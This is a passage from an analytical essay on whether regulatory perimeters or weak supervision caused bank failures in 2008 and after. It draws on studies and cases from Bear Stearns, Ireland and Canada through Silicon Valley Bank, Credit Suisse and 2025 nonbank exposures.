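Losses are a better measure in this respect. In its *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2009, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that write-downs worldwide would reach about $4 trillion by the end of 2010, with about two-thirds falling on banks and the rest on insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and others. It is therefore hard to argue that the damage stayed outside the regulated system. But banks also owned a large share of the world's loans and securities, so they would have taken large losses even if they had been no more reckless than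 anyone else. The figures also record losses where they ended up, so a bank's losses could include those on assets that had been held in its conduit.

It also matters whether the firms failed separately or caused each other to fail. Hennessey and colleagues compare a common shock to food poisoning, where everyone falls ill from the same meal, and contagion to flu. After a common shock, each bank's failure is some evidence about its own supervision, but with contagion, a well-supervised bank may have got into trouble because of an unsupervised firm. Wachovia's mortgages were bad enough to cause trouble on their own, but its run came two weeks after Lehman's bankruptcy and just after Washington Mutual closed. Bank of America needed its special rescue after buying Merrill Lynch, whose losses turned out to be much larger than expected.

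### Ireland and Canada

Ireland's crisis can be explained without shadow banks. Its banks lent heavily to property developers and homebuyers, and the state eventually put about €64 billion into them. Patrick Honohan, who became governor of the Central Bank of Ireland after the crash, led the official inquiry. Its report, Honohan, Donovan and colleagues' *The Irish Banking Crisis* (2010), found a major, systemic failure of bank regulation that was not the fault of any one person, according to The Irish Times' *Main points of Honohan report*. Two lenders, Anglo Irish Bank and Irish Nationwide, were heading for insolvency before Lehman collapsed, so contagion from that collapse can't explain their condition.

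The authorities had some warning. The Central Bank's 2004 financial stability report described the system as sound, but an article published with it, by one of the bank's own economists, estimated that property was overvalued by 55 to 63 percent. The 2007 report predicted a "soft landing" without any calculation to support it, which Honohan called "a triumph of hope over reason", according to the broadcaster RTÉ. He also thought the stress tests had been too weak. The Irish parliament's inquiry report, *Tuarascáil ón gComhchoiste Fiosrúcháin* (2016), also criticized the regulator's "light touch", non-intrusive approach.

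Acting on the 2004 estimate would have taken courage, because prices kept climbing for more than two years and a supervisor who restrained lending would have looked wrong the whole time. The money also came partly from abroad, where savings were plentiful and interest rates low. Social Justice Ireland's *The Regling-Watson Report* recounts that a second official inquiry acknowledged these global influences but still called the crisis "home-made" in crucial ways. The lenders were Irish banks, and Irish officials could have limited their property lending without any new powers over foreign investors.

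Canada is the usual contrast because none of its banks failed or took government capital. Its supervisor normally capped a bank's total assets at 20 times its capital, whereas some firms that failed elsewhere had reached 35 times or more. Canadian banks also relied heavily on deposits. The IMF paper *Why Are Canadian Banks More Resilient?* (Ratnovski and Huang, 2009) compared 72 large banks in rich countries and found that deposit funding was the most important difference.

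Canada had a run outside the banks in August 2007, when investors stopped renewing about C$32 billion of commercial paper issued by conduits that banks had not sponsored. The paper stayed frozen for more than a year, but the main banks kept operating. This suggests that sound banks can survive a run outside the perimeter, at least when the market there is fairly small.

But Canadian banks faced easier conditions than Irish ones. House prices in Canada fell only briefly, the government insured many of the riskier mortgages, and it bought C$69 billion of insured mortgages from lenders to keep credit flowing. From Canada's case alone, we can't separate the effect of the leverage cap from the effects of these other advantages.

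### Stock returns and regulation across countries

Larger samples help with this problem. Beltratti and Stulz (2009), in *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?*, studied 98 deposit-taking banks in 20 countries, each with more than $50 billion of assets. From July 2007 to December 2008, their shares lost 54 percent on average. The worst-performing quarter of the banks lost 87 percent, and the best-performing quarter lost 17 percent. In 2006, the worst group's shares had returned 33 percent and the best group's 8 percent. A supervisor trying to prevent the worst losses would therefore have had to restrain the banks that investors liked most.

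They measured regulation with four indices of the supervisor's powers, its independence, its oversight of capital, and restrictions on activities such as securities trading and real estate. In this first version, banks did better where capital oversight was stricter and supervisors were more independent, but worse where supervisors were more powerful. The last result may have arisen because powerful supervisors made banks raise new capital during the crisis, which protects a bank but hurts its existing shareholders.

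These findings were not very stable. By 2012, *The credit crisis around the globe* (Beltratti and Stulz) found that differences in regulation were mostly unrelated to bank performance, except that restrictions on banks' activities went with better returns. Banks under these restrictions had not looked less risky before the crisis, so the restrictions may simply have kept them out of businesses that turned out badly. Banks with more capital and more stable funding also did better. Regulation could still matter, since a supervisor can demand both.

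*Banks and the Global Credit Crisis* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012) is a poor test of supervision because its indices record formal powers. Beltratti and Stulz acknowledge that an active regulator and a passive one with the same powers may have very different effects. The OTS would have scored well for its legal authority over AIG. The study doesn't test the perimeter account either, because its sample leaves out Northern Rock, the American investment banks and non-bank lenders, as Gorton pointed out in his discussion of the paper.

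Banks under the same supervisors also differed widely. The OCC and the New York Fed supervised both Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase, yet highly rated securitization tranches made up 5.68 percent of Citigroup's assets in 2006 and only 0.69 percent of JPMorgan's (Stulz 2012, *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis?*). JPMorgan's managers evidently made better choices, which a comparison of countries can't show. But good supervision is most useful at a bank whose managers choose badly, so JPMorgan's survival doesn't excuse what the same supervisors allowed at Citigroup.

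*Bank Regulation and Supervision around the World* (Čihák, Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues, 2012), based on a World Bank survey of 143 jurisdictions, came closer to finding that rules mattered. Countries that had a crisis had defined capital more loosely, restricted banks' other activities less, and treated bad loans more leniently, and their banks had held less capital. This fits the view that poor rules for banks caused much of the damage. But this is only a correlation, and countries with large international banks were more exposed to American mortgages whatever their rules.

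### What happens when supervision changes

A simple comparison of closely and lightly supervised banks would be misleading. Supervisors spend more time on troubled banks, so supervision could look as if it caused bad loans. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) found that American banking groups with poor ratings received two to three times as many hours of Federal Reserve supervision as highly rated ones.

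They got around this by using the map of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts, which dates from 1913. Each district pays special attention to its largest banks. At the end of 2014, the largest group in the New York district had $2.6 trillion of assets and the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion, so a medium-sized bank can be a top priority in one district and a low priority in another. The roughly five largest groups in each district received more than twice the supervisory hours that their size, complexity and riskiness would predict.

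Hirtle and colleagues matched these groups with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. The top-ranked groups had a 15 to 25 percent lower share of nonperforming loans and steadier earnings, with the biggest difference in downturns. They were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly. The districts might still differ in ways the matching missed, such as how much competition the banks faced. The method also drops the very largest groups, because they have no match, so it provides little evidence on whether more supervisory hours would have helped at Citigroup.

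An unintended disruption of supervision in the 1980s provides even better evidence. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks then supervised the thrifts in their districts. In September 1983, one of them moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, mainly for better transport links. Of the 48 employees in its supervision division, 37 quit instead of moving. That left two field agents to oversee almost 500 thrifts in five states, and supervision did not return to normal for about two years.

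The rules stayed the same. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, could therefore isolate the effect of supervision by comparing federally chartered thrifts in this district with those elsewhere, which had the same capital requirements and limits on lending. They calculated

effect = (change in the Dallas district) − (change in other districts)

For example, if risky lending rose by 8 percentage points in the Dallas district and by 3 points elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 5 points.

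They found that the loss of supervisors raised risky real estate investments by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points of assets on average, and by more than 7 points at the end of 1985. The affected thrifts also grew 15 to 21 percent more than the others. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, but only because they used more accounting devices. Excluding these, their ratios fell by about 1 percentage point relative to other thrifts, a serious drop in an industry with very little real capital.

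The result held when Kandrac and Schlusche excluded Texas, where an oil and property boom could have produced much of it. It also appeared when they compared Arkansas with neighboring Missouri, neither of which produced much oil. Similar commercial banks in the same district had other supervisors and showed no such change. The extra risk-taking stopped when about 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts arrived for six weeks in early 1986.

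Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the gap in supervision raised the odds of failure by 30 percent and caused about 24 extra failures, which cost $5.4 billion. These figures are rougher than the ones on lending. To get them, Kandrac and Schlusche estimated how much each kind of risk raised the odds of failure in other districts, then applied those estimates to the extra risk in this one.

This is strong evidence that supervision can restrain banks even when the written rules don't change. But the experiment cut supervision from normal to almost nothing. Citigroup already had about 50 resident examiners from the OCC alone, and doubling that number might have had a much smaller effect. The thrifts' new loans were also known to be risky, whereas supervisors considered triple-A tranches safe.

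### The credit bubble

Hennessey and colleagues begin their explanation with a worldwide surplus of savings. China, other developing countries and oil exporters lent large sums to the United States and Europe, interest rates fell, and investors accepted less and less extra return for taking risks. Commercial property, high-yield bonds and loans to heavily indebted companies boomed along with house prices, which is difficult to explain by anything specific to American mortgages. They cite Ben Bernanke's finding that differences in trade and capital flows account for about 31 percent of the variation in house price growth across countries from 2001 to 2006.

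The bubble helps explain why the shock was so large, but not which countries' banks failed. The dissenters list Australia among the countries with housing bubbles, but not among those where banks failed. Germany appears only on the second list, and its banks had bought their exposure abroad. Cheap money made bad lending easier everywhere, but supervisors still had to decide how much of it to allow.

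### Wallison's case against housing policy

Peter Wallison thought his fellow commissioners had skipped the main question, which was why there were so many bad mortgages. In *The Crisis Commission's Failure* (2011), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, he blames government housing policy. In 1992 Congress required a share of the mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought to be loans to people with incomes at or below the local median. The share began at 30 percent and reached 55 percent by 2007. Wallison argues that the two companies then had to compete for these borrowers with other lenders that were under government pressure, and that they all lowered their standards to find enough.

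By his count, this produced 27 million subprime and other risky loans, half of all American mortgages. In 1990 only one in 200 home-purchase loans had a down payment below 3 percent, but by 2007 almost 40 percent did. He points out that earlier housing bubbles, without so many weak loans, had caused only local losses. If he is right, neither a wider perimeter nor tougher examiners would have addressed the main cause, because the government was asking for the loans.

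Housing policy probably did add to the losses at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but it can't explain as much as this argument claims. Ireland, Britain and Spain had housing bubbles without these American rules. The 27 million figure also combines loans of very different quality. For borrowers with credit scores below 660, the Commission's majority found that 6.2 percent of the mortgages Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had bought or guaranteed were seriously delinquent at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3 percent of those that private firms had securitized.

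### Whether regulators knew and did nothing

Barth, Caprio and Levine (2014), in *Misdiagnosis*, argue that American agencies repeatedly saw dangers growing, had the authority to respond, and chose not to. They reject the usual excuses for regulators, including gaps in coverage, too little information and too little power. They add that Iceland, Ireland and Britain had crises even though each had a single regulator for the whole financial system, so better coordination between agencies would not have been enough.

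Their evidence includes the FDIC's own reviews of failed banks. In about 80 percent of these banks, inspectors had identified the fatal problems years before the failure. In about 95 percent of the cases where the FDIC found serious weaknesses, it did not act promptly, although a 1991 law required it to.

These reviews cover only banks that failed, so they may make the examiners' warnings look more accurate than they were. Suppose 400 of 8,000 banks fail, and examiners had criticized 320 of them, or 80 percent. If they had also criticized 20 percent of the 7,600 survivors, or 1,520 banks, then only 17 percent of the banks they criticized failed. Acting against all 1,840 criticized banks might still have been worthwhile, but it would have been much harder to tell which ones were in real danger.

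The SEC's record is harder to defend. It told the public it was supervising the five big investment banks, but it had only seven people to examine their parent companies and finished no inspections of the banks in the 18 months before the collapses. Barth and colleagues count this as a failure to use existing authority. That is less clear because the program was voluntary, but nothing prevented the SEC from assigning more examiners.

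They also blame the Federal Reserve for letting banks, from 1996 onward, hold less capital if they bought credit default swaps from firms such as AIG. The Fed could have withdrawn this benefit without having any power over AIG. But the banks that bought AIG's swaps to reduce their capital requirements were mostly European, so changing the American rule would not have affected most of that business.

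The Dallas thrifts suggest that supervisors can change banks' behavior when they act. After the outside staff arrived in 1986, enforcement actions in the district rose 76 percent from the previous year. Examiners returned to the thrifts at the same time, so the study can't separate the effect of the orders from the effect of the thrifts knowing they were being watched.

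## What happened when regulators widened the perimeter

The Dallas thrifts lost their supervisors while their rules stayed the same. In 2004 the SEC created a program that gave the five big American investment banks new rules and put each whole firm under its supervision, but the SEC did very little supervising. All five banks joined over the following year and a half.

### The SEC's voluntary program

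The European rule that led the OTS to present itself as AIG's group supervisor also affected the five investment banks. To keep operating freely in Europe, each needed one regulator responsible for the entire group. They could have chosen the Federal Reserve or the OTS, depending on the type of deposit-taking subsidiary they owned. Instead, they lobbied the SEC to design a new form of group supervision. Federal Reserve staff later asked several firms why they had gone elsewhere, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reports that the main reason was that the Fed's supervision was more comprehensive than the alternatives.

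The SEC called its program Consolidated Supervised Entities. A firm that joined let the SEC oversee its parent company and its unregulated subsidiaries. In return, its securities dealer could calculate its capital requirement with its own risk models, which the SEC expected to lower the requirement. The main terms were:

- **Capital.** The group had to keep capital of at least 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets, or warn the SEC if it was likely to fall short. The dealer also had to warn the SEC if its capital, before deductions for risk, dropped below $5 billion.
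- **Liquidity.** The group needed enough cash and easily sold securities to last a year without any new unsecured loans. For most of the firms this meant a pool of at least $10 billion. For Bear Stearns, the smallest, it was $5 billion.
- **Leverage.** There was no limit on total assets relative to capital.

A firm could satisfy the capital rule and still be highly leveraged. Suppose it has $330 billion of assets and $10 billion of capital, so its leverage is 33 to 1. If its assets have an average risk weight of 30 percent, they count as $99 billion, and its capital ratio is just over 10 percent. A fall of about 3 percent in the value of its assets would still eliminate its capital.

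The program had about 25 staff. Three monitors followed each firm, mostly through regular meetings and the firm's own reports, and seven others handled inspections. ProPublica's *SEC Oversight of Investment Banks Was in Shambles* puts the firms' combined assets at more than $4 trillion, or over $570 billion per inspector. Unlike the OCC's examiners at Citibank, none of the SEC's staff worked permanently at the firms.

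### Whether the program caused the high leverage

A popular account of the crisis holds that the SEC abolished a strict leverage limit in 2004 and that the investment banks then borrowed as much as they liked. The old rules did include a ratio of 15 to 1, but it compared a dealer's debts with its liquid capital and did not cover the parent company. Most dealers that held customers' accounts used a different test anyway, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. It also calculated the ratio of total assets to equity at four of the five firms:

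| Year-end | Goldman Sachs | Morgan Stanley | Lehman Brothers | Merrill Lynch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 34.5 | 22.5 | 28.4 | 30.9 |
| 2004 | 21.2 | 27.5 | 23.9 | 21.8 |
| 2006 | 23.4 | 31.7 | 26.2 | 21.6 |
| 2007 | 26.2 | 33.4 | 30.7 | 31.9 |

Three of the four firms had higher leverage in 1998, under the old rules, than in 2006. This makes it hard to blame the 2004 change for most of the borrowing. But all four were more leveraged at the end of 2007 than at the end of 2004, so the program didn't restrain them. SEC staff told GAO they had chosen not to set a simple leverage limit, partly because it would treat all assets as equally risky and encourage firms to move some off their balance sheets.

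### How Bear Stearns passed the tests and failed

The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) found, relying on the firm's own figures, that Bear Stearns met the program's capital requirement from the day it joined until the week it collapsed. Bear's liquidity pool grew from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to $21 billion in early March 2008, more than four times what the SEC required.

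The liquidity test had a serious flaw because it assumed that a firm that lost its unsecured loans could still borrow against good collateral. Suppose a firm has a $20 billion liquidity pool, $15 billion of unsecured debt falling due within a year and $80 billion of overnight repo. The firm passes the test with $5 billion to spare. But if lenders refuse to renew a quarter of the repo, repaying them uses up the whole pool in a day. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said that some lenders refused to lend to Bear even when the collateral was government-backed securities worth more than the loan.

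The SEC had also worried that Bear depended too much on unsecured commercial paper, so Bear cut back on it and borrowed more through repo. The inspector general notes that SEC staff thought the switch helped the firm through the summer of 2007. But tens of billions of dollars of the repo was overnight, and that funding disappeared in March 2008.

SEC staff knew about other dangers at Bear Stearns and did little. The firm's mortgage holdings had been rising for years and sometimes exceeded its internal limits. Its risk managers were understaffed and slow to review its models, and some lacked expertise in mortgage securities. The inspector general found no record that the SEC had discussed with Bear what would happen if the mortgage market froze while mortgages were going bad.

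An outside expert, the finance professor Albert Kyle, also found no evidence that the SEC had pressed Bear to raise capital before March 2008. Staff acted as though they had no mandate to ask for more capital while Bear's capital ratio stayed above 10 percent. But the international standards behind that ratio called for supervisors to expect more than the minimum and to step in early. Bond investors were more worried than the staff, and by March a ten-year Bear bond recently issued at 3.62 percentage points above Treasury yields was trading at 4.60 points above them.

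A separate SEC division was reviewing Bear's 2006 annual report and took seven and a half months to send the firm its questions about subprime exposure. Bear got several extensions and replied on January 31, 2008. The SEC finished reading the reply on April 2, more than two weeks after JPMorgan had agreed to buy the firm. SEC examiners were also at Bear's offices the week it collapsed, carrying out their first full examination of the firm since it had joined the program more than two years earlier.

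### Lack of power or lack of will

The inspector general did not claim that these lapses caused the collapse. The SEC division that ran the program rejected the report as fundamentally flawed, according to GAO. Cox accepted the report's criticisms but attributed the lapses to the law. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said that "voluntary regulation does not work" because firms could leave whenever they chose and no agency had clear legal authority over them.

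Harvey Goldschmid, one of the commissioners when the SEC adopted the program, disagreed. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the SEC had plenty of practical power if it wanted to use it. Some evidence supports him. SEC officials told the inquiry that they could have asked Bear to reduce its leverage or hold more cash. According to GAO, four firms changed their capital calculations after SEC reviews.

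Cox's explanation is still partly right. A firm that disliked the SEC's demands could have threatened to move to the OTS, which may have made the staff timid. But that doesn't explain why the staff finished no inspections in 18 months, or why the SEC approved four of the five firms, including Bear, before completing the inspections that were supposed to come first. Weak authority and lack of effort both contributed to the program's nominal coverage.

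The program is also close to a test of what would have happened if investment banks had faced bank-style rules before the crisis, because it used the same international capital standards as commercial banks. In testimony available on the SEC website, Cox told Congress in September 2008 that the program had borrowed its capital and liquidity measures from commercial banking, with similarly unfortunate results. Applying those rules to more firms also spread their flaws. The test is imperfect because better supervisors might have made up for some of those flaws.

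### Goodhart's boundary problem

The investment banks had little reason to avoid the SEC's program because it burdened them so little. Stricter regulation can push business outside the perimeter. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) that this happens because effective regulation penalizes firms inside the perimeter relative to those just outside.

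Take a bank and a finance company that both lend at 5 percent and borrow at 4 percent, with $5 of capital for every $100 of loans. Each earns $5, pays $3.80 on its $95 of debt and keeps $1.20, a return of 24 percent on the owners' money. (This ignores running costs and bad loans.)

A regulator then makes the bank hold $10 of capital. The bank is safer, but it now earns $1.40 on $10, a return of 14 percent. To get back to 24 percent, it would have to charge borrowers 6 percent interest. The finance company can offer 5.5 percent, take the customers and still earn more than before. Investors see its higher return and move their money there too.

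In a panic, the flow reverses because the finance company's lenders have no deposit insurance and the company has only half the bank's capital. The lenders withdraw their money and look for somewhere protected, so the company has to sell its loans or stop lending just when its customers most need credit. A rule that made the bank safer has therefore added to the boom outside the bank and to the rush back afterwards.

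Goodhart thought critics would always attack a boundary for driving business away and treating competitors unequally, and that they would be right up to a point, but he didn't conclude that regulators should give up. A rule's effect depends heavily on how much business moves. If the bank loses a tenth of its loans to the finance company, the rule has probably made the system safer, but if it loses nearly all of them, the rule has mostly changed who does the risky lending.

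Goodhart and Lastra (2010), in *Border problems*, added the boundary between countries, where legal and regulatory systems differ. A bank can escape a national rule by booking business abroad, and a foreign competitor can enter the market without following it. Before the crisis, Britain's regulator set a separate capital requirement for each British bank, but branches of foreign banks in Britain answered to their home countries' regulators. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, found that when higher requirements led the British-regulated banks to lend less, the foreign branches lent more and made up about a third of the difference, so most of the reduction remained.

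### What the United States added after 2008

The largest extension of the perimeter happened before Congress passed any reform. The mergers and conversions of 2008 put four of the five investment banks under the Federal Reserve's supervision, which they had avoided until then. The fifth, Lehman, went bankrupt. The SEC ended its voluntary program because no independent firms were left in it.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the OTS and gave regulators authority over swaps. It required dealers to send many standard swaps through a clearing house, a firm that becomes the counterparty to each side. If a bank and a hedge fund agree on a $100 million swap, each might post $3 million in collateral at the start, and every day the side that has lost money pays the loss to the clearing house. If the hedge fund fails, the clearing house uses the hedge fund's $3 million first, then a pool of money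 contributed by its members.

This would have stopped a seller from building up a position like AIG's with almost no collateral up front, provided the contracts were standard enough to clear. AIG's swaps on CDOs probably weren't, but Dodd-Frank also set separate collateral rules for uncleared swaps. But clearing concentrates risk in a few clearing houses and can force many firms to find cash on the same day. *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance*, an essay by the economist Gustavo Pessoa on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, points out that an investor facing a margin call has to sell something even if its long-term position is sound.

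Dodd-Frank also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators that can place a large nonbank under Federal Reserve supervision. It designated AIG, the insurer Prudential and the lending arm of General Electric in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in 2014. By October 2018 none of them remained designated, because MetLife had won in court and the council had released the other three. General Electric's lending arm had sold more than half of its assets, so its designation may have worked as intended by encouraging a risky firm to shrink. The other releases suggest that it is hard to keep a large company inside a perimeter when it can argue for leaving.

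### Where the lending went

Banks faced higher capital requirements and tougher supervision after the crisis, so the boundary problem predicts that nonbanks would gain business. They did, although regulation was only one of the reasons.

The clearest shift was in American home loans. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, found that the share of mortgages made by nonbank lenders nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. They compared places where regulation of local banks increased more with places where it increased less. The increases came from capital rules, lawsuits over earlier mortgages, the treatment of rights to collect mortgage payments, and the move of many thrifts from the OTS to the OCC. Banks shrank more where regulation increased more, and nonbanks filled part of the gap. Using a model fitted to the data, they attributed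 about 60 percent of the nonbanks' growth to regulation and 30 percent to better technology.

The OTS result concerns a change of supervisor as well as a change in the rules. It suggests that stricter supervision, like stricter rules, can push business outside the perimeter, so the boundary problem is not a reason to prefer supervision to regulation.

Only part of the risk moved with the lending. Nonbank mortgage lenders sold most of their loans, largely with backing from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or other government programs, which bore the risk of default. The lenders relied on short-term bank credit to fund each loan until they could sell it.

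*The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) studies large corporate loans. Several lenders share each loan, so the paper can compare what different lenders did with the same loan at the same time. This means the results can't be explained by weaker banks having worse borrowers. Banks with less capital sold more of their loan shares, particularly in loans with high capital requirements, and nonbanks bought them. In the 2008 crisis, loans held by nonbanks with unstable funding were less likely to be renewed and had larger swings in price. This is direct evidence for the part of Goodhart's argument about panics.

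### The leveraged lending guidance

In March 2013 American bank regulators issued guidance on leveraged loans, which go to companies that already have a lot of debt. The regulators were especially concerned about loans that raised a company's debt above six times its yearly earnings (before interest, taxes and some other costs). Guidance sets out what supervisors expect but isn't binding, so its effect depends on examiners.

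Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk*, found that banks did not cut leveraged lending much until regulators clarified their guidance on it in late 2014. Then the largest and most closely supervised banks cut back, and nonbanks took over much of the lending. The nonbanks also borrowed more from banks, possibly to fund the new loans, so some of the risk may have returned to the banks.

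A bank can take less risk by lending to a fund than by lending directly to an indebted company. Suppose a bank lends such a company $100 million and the loan loses half its value. The bank loses $50 million. If the bank instead lends $65 million to a fund that adds $35 million of its investors' money and makes the same loan, the investors take the first $35 million of the loss and the bank loses $15 million. The bank is safer as long as the fund really has that much investor money and the bank doesn't respond to the lower risk by lending more. Kim and colleagues couldn't tell whether the guidance had made the financial system as a whole safer. They also found no sign that the nonbanks had looser lending standards than the banks.

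### Measuring the regulatory perimeter

The share of American finance outside the perimeter shrank, although these studies might suggest the opposite. In *A Macroprudential Perspective on the Regulatory Boundaries of U.S. Financial Assets*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Arseneau, Brang and colleagues (2022) calculated the share of American financial institutions' assets that belonged to firms without a prudential regulator, meaning one concerned with their soundness. It was around 35 percent from 1980 to the late 1990s and had fallen to about 25 percent by 2020.

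Much of the difference comes from how the paper classifies firms. It counts money market funds, mutual funds and securities dealers as regulated because the SEC oversees them. By this measure, the Reserve Primary Fund and Bear Stearns's dealer were inside the perimeter in 2008. When business moves from a bank to a mutual fund, it leaves bank regulation but stays inside the perimeter as the paper defines it. Banks and similar institutions held about two-thirds of regulated assets in the early 1980s but only one-third in 2020.

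The unregulated group also mixes institutions with different risks. Pension funds made up roughly 70 percent of it in 2020, judging by the paper's figures. Workers can't usually withdraw their pensions overnight, so a pension fund is much less vulnerable to a run than an issuer of commercial paper. The unregulated share also leaves out hedge funds and private equity firms, for which there were no separate data. Arseneau and colleagues cite an estimate that these held assets equal to about 12 percent of a year's national output. Adding them would raise the 2020 share by only about 2 percentage points, but they matter more than their size suggests if they are highly leveraged.

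The measure is more useful for spotting changes over a credit boom. As credit grew in the boom of the 1980s, the share held by unregulated firms fell relative to its trend, but in the boom before 2008 it rose. The correlation between this share and credit was −0.67 over the first 20 years of the data and +0.40 over the last 20. Arseneau and colleagues think a rising unregulated share during a boom could serve as a warning, though they make no claim about causation. Two booms are very little evidence for a warning system, but the second fits Goodhart's account.

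The start of the pandemic loosely fits it too. Between the end of 2019 and the middle of 2020, assets at regulated institutions grew from $75.4 trillion to $79.1 trillion, while those at unregulated ones barely changed. Money may have been moving to safety, although emergency action by the Treasury and the Federal Reserve affected both groups.

The paper also shows that the main tools for preventing a crisis can reach only a small part of the system. The Federal Reserve's stress tests covered firms with about 20 percent of regulated assets. The countercyclical capital buffer, an extra requirement that regulators can raise in a boom, reached about 35 percent. These figures support the perimeter account's claim that stricter bank rules can't protect everything. But the banks that needed rescuing in 2008 were within regulators' reach, as were the most important failures of 2023.

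### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, had $209 billion of assets at the end of 2022. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit. It had put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold some of these bonds at a loss and planned to raise capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on March 9 and asked to withdraw about $100 billion more on March 10, when regulators closed the bank.

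Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published its own review, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The review found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and that when they found problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

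Examiners criticized Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity stress tests and emergency funding plans in late 2021 but continued to rate its liquidity as satisfactory. In the summer of 2022, they lowered its management rating and began preparing a formal agreement to make it improve. They did not issue a finding about its interest rate models until that November, after rates had risen sharply. The bank failed before they finished the agreement.

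This looks a lot like the account of 2008 that blames supervision. The bank was inside the perimeter, its weaknesses were visible in its published accounts, and its supervisors had the authority to act. The case resembles Citigroup in 2005 more than Bear Stearns, because examiners wrote down many of the problems and then failed to follow through.

The rules had also become weaker. A 2018 law and the Federal Reserve's changes in 2019 exempted banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size from some requirements, and Barr's review partly attributed less assertive supervision to these changes. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have had to meet the full liquidity coverage ratio, which requires enough easily sold assets to cover a month of heavy withdrawals. The review estimated that the bank would have fallen about 9 percent short in December 2022. That shortfall would have given examiners an objective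 reason to intervene, but the ratio is designed for withdrawals spread over weeks, and the run on the bank took a day and a half.

Timing would have mattered even with bolder examiners. By the summer of 2022 the bonds had lost a great deal of value, and selling them would have forced the bank to book the losses. Supervisors could have demanded new capital then, while investors were calmer. But to prevent the losses, they would have had to stop the bank from buying so many long-term bonds in 2021, when interest rates were close to zero and its profits were high.

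### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse had a much more attentive supervisor and failed anyway. FINMA, the Swiss regulator that replaced the Federal Banking Commission, reported in December 2023 that it had carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank from 2018 to 2022. It identified 382 points that needed action and considered 113 of them high or critical risks. Over a longer period, it also completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank.

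Scandals and losses continued at Credit Suisse, which lost more than $5 billion in 2021 on a single client, the investment firm Archegos. Customers withdrew very large sums in the autumn of 2022. On March 15, 2023, FINMA and the Swiss central bank said that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later, the authorities arranged its sale to UBS.

As with Bear Stearns, meeting the requirements did not save the bank once its customers had lost confidence. The capital ratio measured its cushion against losses on existing assets, but customers were worried about whether the bank would be profitable in the future and whether other customers would leave first.

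FINMA argued that it had used its powers to the full and that they were too weak. It could not fine banks, so it asked for that power and for rules making individual managers responsible for particular areas. The request seems fair, but FINMA's limited powers are not a complete defense. After recording 113 serious problems at Credit Suisse, it could restrict the bank's business or require it to hold more capital, and it did take some steps of this kind. It is uncertain whether firmer steps could have saved the bank. Bear Stearns had almost no inspections and Credit Suisse had more than 100, yet neither regulator got its bank to change enough, which makes it hard to judge supervision by the number of inspections.

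### Banks, nonbanks and supervision in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, the connection between banks and nonbanks that Kim and colleagues had noticed in leveraged lending had become a general concern. That October, the IMF estimated that American and European banks had about $4.5 trillion of exposure to nonbanks. Some of that exposure was to private credit funds, which lend directly to companies and have taken over a good deal of business from banks.

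A failure in September 2025 showed how the losses can reach banks. Tricolor, an American company that sold used cars and lent buyers the money, filed for bankruptcy amid allegations that it had pledged the same loans to several lenders. Tricolor was not a bank, but banks had financed it, and JPMorgan Chase wrote off $170 million, a small sum beside its profit of more than $14 billion that quarter. The car-parts maker First Brands collapsed the same month with more than $10 billion of debts, some owed to private funds and some in financing arrangements that other creditors had not known about.

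Neither failure caused a wider panic, and losses of this size are no reason to expect one, but the failures do suggest a gap in information. Several banks lent to Tricolor, and each could examine its own loan, but none could easily see what the company had promised the others. Pessoa proposes that regulators routinely map these connections and include nonbanks in their stress tests, without regulating every fund like a bank. His essay offers no data on how well this would work, but the proposal does address a problem regulators also had in 2008, when they could not tell who owed what to whom.

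Meanwhile, American bank supervision was changing. In late 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on serious financial risks and pay less attention to procedures and paperwork. This instruction addresses a criticism of supervision before 2008, when the OCC checked Citigroup's process for reviewing its guarantees without asking how much the bank could lose. But the Federal Reserve Board also planned to cut its supervision staff by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. The cuts may make the new approach harder to carry out, because judging the size of a risk takes more skill and time than checking a procedure.

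On December 5, 2025, the OCC and the FDIC withdrew the leveraged lending guidance, which they said had been too restrictive and had pushed business to nonbanks. In effect, they responded to the boundary problem by loosening the rules for banks instead of adding rules for nonbanks. Some of the lending may return to banks, where examiners can see it, but it may also bring the losses that the guidance was meant to keep out of banks.

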